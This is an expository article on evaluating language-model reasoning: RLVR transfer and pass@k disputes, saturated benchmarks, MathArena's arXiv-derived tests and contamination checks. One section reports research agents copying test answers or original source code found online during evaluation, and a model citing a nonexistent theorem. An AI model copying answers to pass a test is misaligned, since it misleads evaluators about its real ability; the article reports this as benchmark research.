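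Transfer may depend mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on six subjects and reported that mathematics, code and science improved easily after training on other subjects. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in pretraining data, needed training problems of their own. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), some models had no ordinary pretraining. They could write coherent solutions to contest problems, but models trained on either mathematics or code failed at the other. If mathematics training mainly brings out programming skills that a model already has, a model that doesn't improve at code may only have had few such skills to begin with.

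### Whether RLVR adds ability

These explanations bear on a wider dispute about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument rests on pass@k with a large k. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their base models when each had a few attempts per problem, but that the base models solved more when each had many.

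Both can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves one 60% of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1 has risen from 10% to 30%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that RLVR can widen the range of problems a model solves if training goes on long enough. Chen and colleagues also disagree with Yue and colleagues. They gave their 7-billion-parameter model 1,024 attempts at each of the newer LiveCodeBench problems, and it stayed about 10 points ahead of its starting model at every k. This appears to be the final version of their model, which had also trained on code, so the result is about RLVR in general, not transfer from mathematics. The starting model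 had already learned from R1's solutions, so it was not a base model like those in the original dispute.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one model. The table gives their results, in percent, for Qwen3-14B-Base before and after RLVR on mathematics. CodeContests is a set of programming problems, and BoxNet is a puzzle about moving boxes to their targets.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
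|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

The AIME figures are weak evidence of ability. Each change in pass@1024 comes from two questions, and on three of those four questions, one of the two models compared had between one and three correct answers in 1,024 attempts while the other had none. An AIME question has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one, and a model can easily get credit for a problem it has no idea how to solve. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier work has shown that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model scores higher.

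Programs are much harder to guess, and the individual problems are more informative than the totals. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the training, pass@1 on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but pass@1024 fell from 63.1% to 60.5%. The trained model failed 22 problems that the base model had solved, and solved 12 that the base model had failed. That difference could be due to chance, but some of the changes on individual problems can't be. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, for example by sorting the list first. After training, every program the model wrote for it was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the number of correct attempts rose from 0 to 74.

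Cheng and colleagues explain such changes with a simplified mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning favors strategies that worked on similar training problems. In the limit, the trained model uses only the favored strategies, in the same proportions as before. If S is the set of favored strategies and M the set that would solve a new problem, the chance of picking a strategy that works becomes

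P(after) = P(S and M) / P(S)

where both probabilities on the right are those of the base model.

Suppose the base model uses strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and that training favors A and C so strongly that the model stops using B. On a problem that only C can solve, the chance of success rises from 20% to 20/70, or 29%. On a problem that only B can solve, it falls from 30% to zero. Both changes occur without the model learning a new strategy. The same calculation applies to gains and losses in a subject not included in the training.

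Real models may not be so limited. Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort solutions to 240 questions by strategy, using 16 solutions per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as their account predicts. But 12.7% of the later solutions used a strategy that hadn't appeared among the earlier 16. On one LiveCodeBench problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of 16 attempts. These strategies may not be new to the model, since a strategy it used 5% of the time before training would be missing from 16 attempts in 44% of cases.

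In practice, adding ability is hard to distinguish from improving reliability. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma's successes in 1,024 attempts rose from 0 to 749 after training. The base model's true success rate could have been as high as 0.3%, so it may already have been able to produce the strategy, but too rarely to be useful.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with new kinds of problem instead of more attempts. It separates harder versions of familiar problems, problems that combine skills learned separately, and problems that need a different method from the familiar one. Reinforcement learning clearly helped with the harder versions, but much less with the combinations and hardly at all with problems that needed a different method. Finding a different method is closer to what people usually mean by learning to reason than a gain on LiveCodeBench is, since a model can do well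 on a new coding problem with a standard algorithm.

In tests on OMEGA by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score from 11.4% to 17.7%, and adding the coding problems raised it to 25.1%, so practice at code may have helped with mathematics. Gemma's score didn't improve. The OMEGA scores are averages over all three kinds of problem, so improvement on harder versions alone could account for Qwen's gains. Chen and colleagues saw no such benefit from code when they trained on it after mathematics, as AIME scores moved by a point or less.

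### Reading the combinations

The table lists the main combinations of results after training on mathematics. "New" means newer than both the starting model's cutoff and the training data, so a gain on old LiveCodeBench problems doesn't count in the third column.

| Old mathematics | New mathematics | New code | Compatible with | Control that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | Memorized answers, or new tests that are too hard or too small to show progress | Change the numbers in the old questions, confirm that they are equally hard, and see whether the gain survives |
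| Up | Up | Flat | Better mathematics in general, or practice at recurring problem types | Test on mathematics problems where the familiar method fails |
| Up | Up | Down | Real progress in mathematics with damage to coding habits, or a loss of programming skill | Retrain briefly on the format of coding answers, using no contest problems, and test again |
| Up | Up | Up | Better reasoning, better formatting or longer answers | Give the starting model its best prompt and the same amount of working, and train another copy on chat prompts |
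| Up | Flat | Up | Better formatting or longer answers along with memorized mathematics, or chance on a small new contest | Apply the same prompt and length controls, and add more new contests |
| Flat | Up | Up | An old test on which the model already scored near the maximum | Use harder old questions |

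## How live benchmarks age and what replaces them

A live benchmark protects against contamination only while it has questions newer than the training data of the models being tested. It becomes static when its maintainers stop adding questions or when testers keep using an old time window. Both have happened to LiveCodeBench. Its newest problems are from April 2025, and in September 2026 Vals AI, a company that runs models on well-known tests, still described version 6 as the latest version. Vals AI also scores models on the whole collection, which goes back to May 2023, so a recent model may have trained on every problem in the test.

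### Scores that share a version label

A "LiveCodeBench v6" score may cover all 1,055 problems or only the newest 175. The official software labels the full set "release_v6" and the newest problems "v6", according to systems-analysis.ru, but papers often write "v6" for either.

Suppose a model solves 92% of the first 880 problems and 76% of the newest 175. Its score is 76% if the label covers only the newest problems and 89% if it covers all 1,055. A rival with 82% could look better or worse, depending on which set each developer used. The broader score also hides the 16-point drop on newer problems, which a live benchmark is meant to reveal.

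Two scores on the same problems may come from different procedures. The official software takes ten answers per problem and averages their scores, but some testers take a single answer or let the model repair failed code. The "lite" version may also let more wrong programs pass. Differences in time limits and computer load have a smaller effect, usually under half a point.

### Leading models near the maximum

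LiveCodeBench and the older AIME exams are saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the tests to separate them. Vals AI has therefore archived both tests and no longer runs them on new models. On September 1, 2026, the top three models on its LiveCodeBench table were Claude Fable 5.1 (90.5%), Claude Fable 5 (89.8%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (89.5%).

Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) covers the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025, with eight runs per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was first in April with 98.1%, or nine wrong answers out of 480. The top 12 models were within 2.7 points of each other, which is less than two of the 60 questions.

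The LiveCodeBench ranking also looks odd in places. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 82.6%, slightly less than the much older o3 and about the same as o4-mini. On MathArena's current research questions, o4-mini has an estimated score of 17.6%, while GPT-5.6 is above 54%. Although the subjects differ, OpenAI is unlikely to have made so much progress in mathematics and none in programming.

Some of the remaining errors on a saturated test may come from flawed questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes this problem in Apex, a set of 2025 contest problems that MathArena chose because the best models failed them. At a late stage the set had 24 questions, and closer checking showed that 12 of them had flaws that made them unsolvable for the models. Most contest problems are sound, but the flawed ones make up a growing share of the failures as models improve. A model that scores 100% on a test with flawed questions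 may even have learned the faulty answers.

A high score doesn't by itself show contamination. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the same month as that year's AIME, and got a nearly perfect score on the new exam. A model that good could get 98% on the 2024 and 2025 exams without leaked answers. It may still have seen them, but they could raise its score by almost nothing, so comparing its scores on old and new exams can no longer reveal a leak.

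### From contests to research papers

MathArena has retired its contest benchmarks because of saturation and worries about contamination. It now takes its questions from recent mathematics papers on arXiv, a public site where researchers post their work. There are three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Active questions | New edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath | Give the final answer to a research question | 157 | Monthly |
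| BrokenArXiv | Respond to a request to prove a false claim | 163 | Monthly |
| ArXivLean | Write a proof that a program can check | 53 | Every three months |

Since August 2026, MathArena has built ArXivMath in four steps, the first three of which use GPT-6 Astra:

1. The model reads the abstracts of new papers and rejects about 95% of them as unsuitable.
2. It reads the full text of each remaining paper and writes one question with a single answer, favoring problems that earlier papers had left open.
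3. It checks the question against the paper. The answer must be unique and new, and the question must include every definition a solver needs and give no hints.
4. A person reviews the question and corrects it if necessary.

Building an edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review, and MathArena retires it after three months. Running models on it can cost much more. Gemini 4 Argon averages about $11.50 per problem across the three benchmarks, so at that rate a single attempt at the 57 August questions would cost about $650. MathArena skipped the July edition because it couldn't afford to build and run it.

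One question from the first edition, in December 2025, concerns networks of one-way arrows in which each point touches at most four arrows. Models had to find what share of the points one may need to delete, in the worst case, to remove every closed loop. The answer is 3/7, which comes from a symmetric network of seven points. In 89.6% of attempts, models answered 2/5, which comes from the most obvious network of five points. Gemini 3 Flash often attributed this answer to a nonexistent theorem. The models that answered 3/7 had found the right network, but none correctly proved that no other network requires deleting a larger share. New questions prevent models from relying on memorized answers, but a model can still reach the correct answer through a partly wrong argument.

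The other two benchmarks assess the argument more directly. In BrokenArXiv, a model gets no points for claiming to prove the false statement, one for changing it without saying so, two for admitting that it has no proof, and three for pointing out that the statement is false. On the August edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to prove a false statement in 168 responses. It called the statement false in 77 of them and admitted it had no proof in the other 91.

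On the September edition, MathArena also gave GPT-6.1 Sol the true version of each statement. The model misjudged what was true in only four responses, all about the same result. Each time, it relied on a well-known 1996 "theorem" that a counterexample in the source paper had just disproved. The counterexample was probably too recent to be in the model's training data, so recalling the older result lowered its score.

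ArXivLean requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, so remembering or guessing a number doesn't help. It is also the hardest of the three. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 25 of the 53 statements and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 19, a difference that could be due to chance. The questions are still a selection, because a reviewer keeps only statements whose proofs can reasonably be written in Lean.

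### What the 80.6% score measures

GPT-6.1 Sol leads MathArena with an "expected performance" of 80.6%. This is the average score over all the active questions in the three benchmarks. Because running every model on every question is too expensive, MathArena estimates the missing scores as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. MathArena fits these values to all its results, including those from retired tests. When it withheld 258 known results and predicted them this way, the predictions were off by 5.5 points on average.

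Scores for GPT-6.1 Sol have been published for every active edition, so its overall figure depends little on such estimates. It averages about 93% on ArXivMath, 83% on BrokenArXiv and 36% on ArXivLean. BrokenArXiv gives partial credit, so the overall figure isn't the share of research problems the model can solve. A model that gave up on every question in all three benchmarks would get two thirds of the BrokenArXiv points and about 29% overall.

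The questions have also become harder, so scores from different dates can't be compared directly. An earlier summary of *Beyond Benchmarks* reports 74% for GPT-5.5 on research-level questions. On the current set, GPT-5.5 scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 54.3%. The score fell because MathArena changed its mix of tasks and, in August, began choosing harder problems.

### Similar scores before and after a model's release

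MathArena publishes its questions and answers, so models can train on old editions. Its evidence against contamination is that a model's scores on editions from before and after the model's release are almost always very consistent. This suggests that there are no large leaks, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The first difficulty is that a model usually comes out months after its training cutoff. If a model with an April cutoff comes out in September, its scores on the August and October editions should be similar whether or not leaked questions help, because both editions are too recent to have leaked into its training data. Testing for an effect requires editions from before the cutoff, and ArXivMath has existed only since December 2025.

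The editions are also small. MathArena's page on Hugging Face lists 17 questions for December 2025, 23 for January and 32 for February. For a model that solves 60% of such questions, with one attempt at each, the December and January scores could differ by about 31 points through chance alone. Recent editions are larger, as the table of ArXivMath scores shows, in percent:

| Model | August (57 questions) | September (53 questions) | October (47 questions) |
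|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

Kimi's score fell by more than 18 points between September and October. A leak is an unlikely explanation, because MathArena tested the model by the autumn of 2026, so it can hardly have trained on papers from September. The same drop would look like a leak if the September edition had been a year old. The other four models fell by about 4 points on average, which suggests that the October questions were somewhat harder. Chance could explain the rest of Kimi's drop, since the margin of error on it is between 16 and 19 points, depending on how independent its repeated answers are. MathArena's own intervals still treat them as independent, and one extends to 101.3%. A leak that added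 5 or 10 points to a model's score could easily go unnoticed in data like these.

Changes in how MathArena builds the editions add to the problem. The August revision made the questions harder and gave models a computer to work with, so if a model was also released that month, comparing its scores before and after mixes three changes. Scores also depend on which model writes the questions. MathArena had three models write 65 questions each from September's papers, without human review. Gemini 4 Argon solved 76% of the questions GPT-6.1 Sol wrote but only 52% of its own. The models ranked the same on all three sets, so the choice of question writer affects comparisons over time more than comparisons between models. *Test of Time* also found that scores on questions written by a language model can stay steady even when the source papers were in the training data.

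Subtracting a control model's drop in score, as Zhang and Stadie did for LiveCodeBench, would be a stronger test. For a model whose training cutoff falls between two editions, the controls could be older models whose cutoffs precede both. Averaging over many models and pairs of editions would reduce the noise.

A developer can also train on this type of question without using any from the test. MathArena ran its own pipelines on older papers, produced almost 6,000 questions with solutions, and trained a small Qwen model on answers that a larger one wrote. The small model gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. It may have learned some research mathematics, or only what such questions tend to look like. Comparing scores on old and new editions can't distinguish these explanations, because this training should help equally on both.

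### Answers found during the test

A training cutoff offers no protection if a model can search the web. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes search-time contamination, in which an agent looking for information finds the test question together with its answer. Across three general-knowledge and science tests in the study, agents found labeled copies of the test data on Hugging Face for about 3% of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked the site.

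The best measurements of the effect come from medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tracked the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six medical tests. On one of them, its working answer was right 19% of the time just before it opened a page containing the solution and 79% just after. The first figure is artificially low because steps where the agent hadn't yet proposed an answer counted as wrong. Still, the agent clearly used what it found, and in one recorded case it dropped its own reasoning to copy the answer.

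Finding an answer online often makes little difference to the total score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could have answered nearly all of them anyway. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic flagged 11 problems that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in an unintended way, blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still solved eight of them, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Leaks should matter more on problems that a model can't yet solve by itself, which are the ones that separate leading models.

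Programming agents can also look up answers online when their task comes from a public project. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on code for games, four of five setups downloaded the original source code when they had network access, and reviewers found direct copying among the runs they inspected. *SWE-sweep* (2026), in which agents look for bugs in real software, blocks internet access because the web could reveal the original bug reports and fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also blocks retrieval but warns that this does not prevent memorization, because the fixes in its public projects are older than the models it tests.

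ArXivMath is especially exposed to search because the paper containing the solution is public before MathArena writes the question, whereas contest questions come out before their solutions. A model with a search engine could look up the paper, so MathArena runs models in a closed environment with Python and SageMath, a program for advanced mathematics, but no internet access. This makes the test less like real research, which includes looking up earlier results. The scores therefore measure what a model can do with its own knowledge and these tools, and may understate what it can do with access to published work.

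### Problems that nobody had solved

Problems that nobody has solved would be the least contaminated questions. A model can't have memorized a proof that didn't exist when it was trained, although it may have learned every method the proof uses. There is also a small risk that a supposedly open problem has an old solution that everyone has overlooked.

The August 2026 edition of ArXivMath comes close to this ideal. For 25 of its 57 questions, an earlier paper had stated the answer as unknown, and the source paper was the first to settle it. GPT-6.1 Sol got only two of the 57 wrong, so it answered at least 23 of those 25 correctly. MathArena was already using the model to build the September edition of BrokenArXiv, so the model had little time to train on papers from August. Memorization is therefore a poor explanation for this result. However, some of the answers may have been easier to find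 than to prove, as with the network of seven points. The questions are also probably easier than open problems in general, because mathematicians had just managed to solve them.

Unlike most announcements of solved problems, this result includes a count of the failures. When an AI system solves an open problem, as Google DeepMind's FunSearch did in combinatorics, the solution shows that the system can do such work at least once, but not how often. A developer who tries 500 open problems with a model that can solve 2% of them will have about ten new theorems to announce, and readers will hear little about the other 490. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a published result may have been selected from many attempts. Of the 24 systems whose publications they examined, only 38% had released the random seeds or the records needed to reproduce a run.

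Solved problems are just as unhelpful for comparing training methods. To credit a new proof to RLVR, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts, and repeat this on enough problems to rule out luck. They would also have to do this before the proof is published, because after that the solution is public and the next generation of models may train on it.

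*Beyond Benchmarks* suggests testing models on open problems by writing each problem in Lean as a statement and its negation, then asking the model to prove either one. Nobody would need to know the answer in advance, because the Lean checker would accept only a valid proof. If researchers fixed the list of problems beforehand and reported every attempt, the test would also give a success rate. Early on, most models might score too close to zero for the test to distinguish them. Each problem would also leave the list once a model had solved it.
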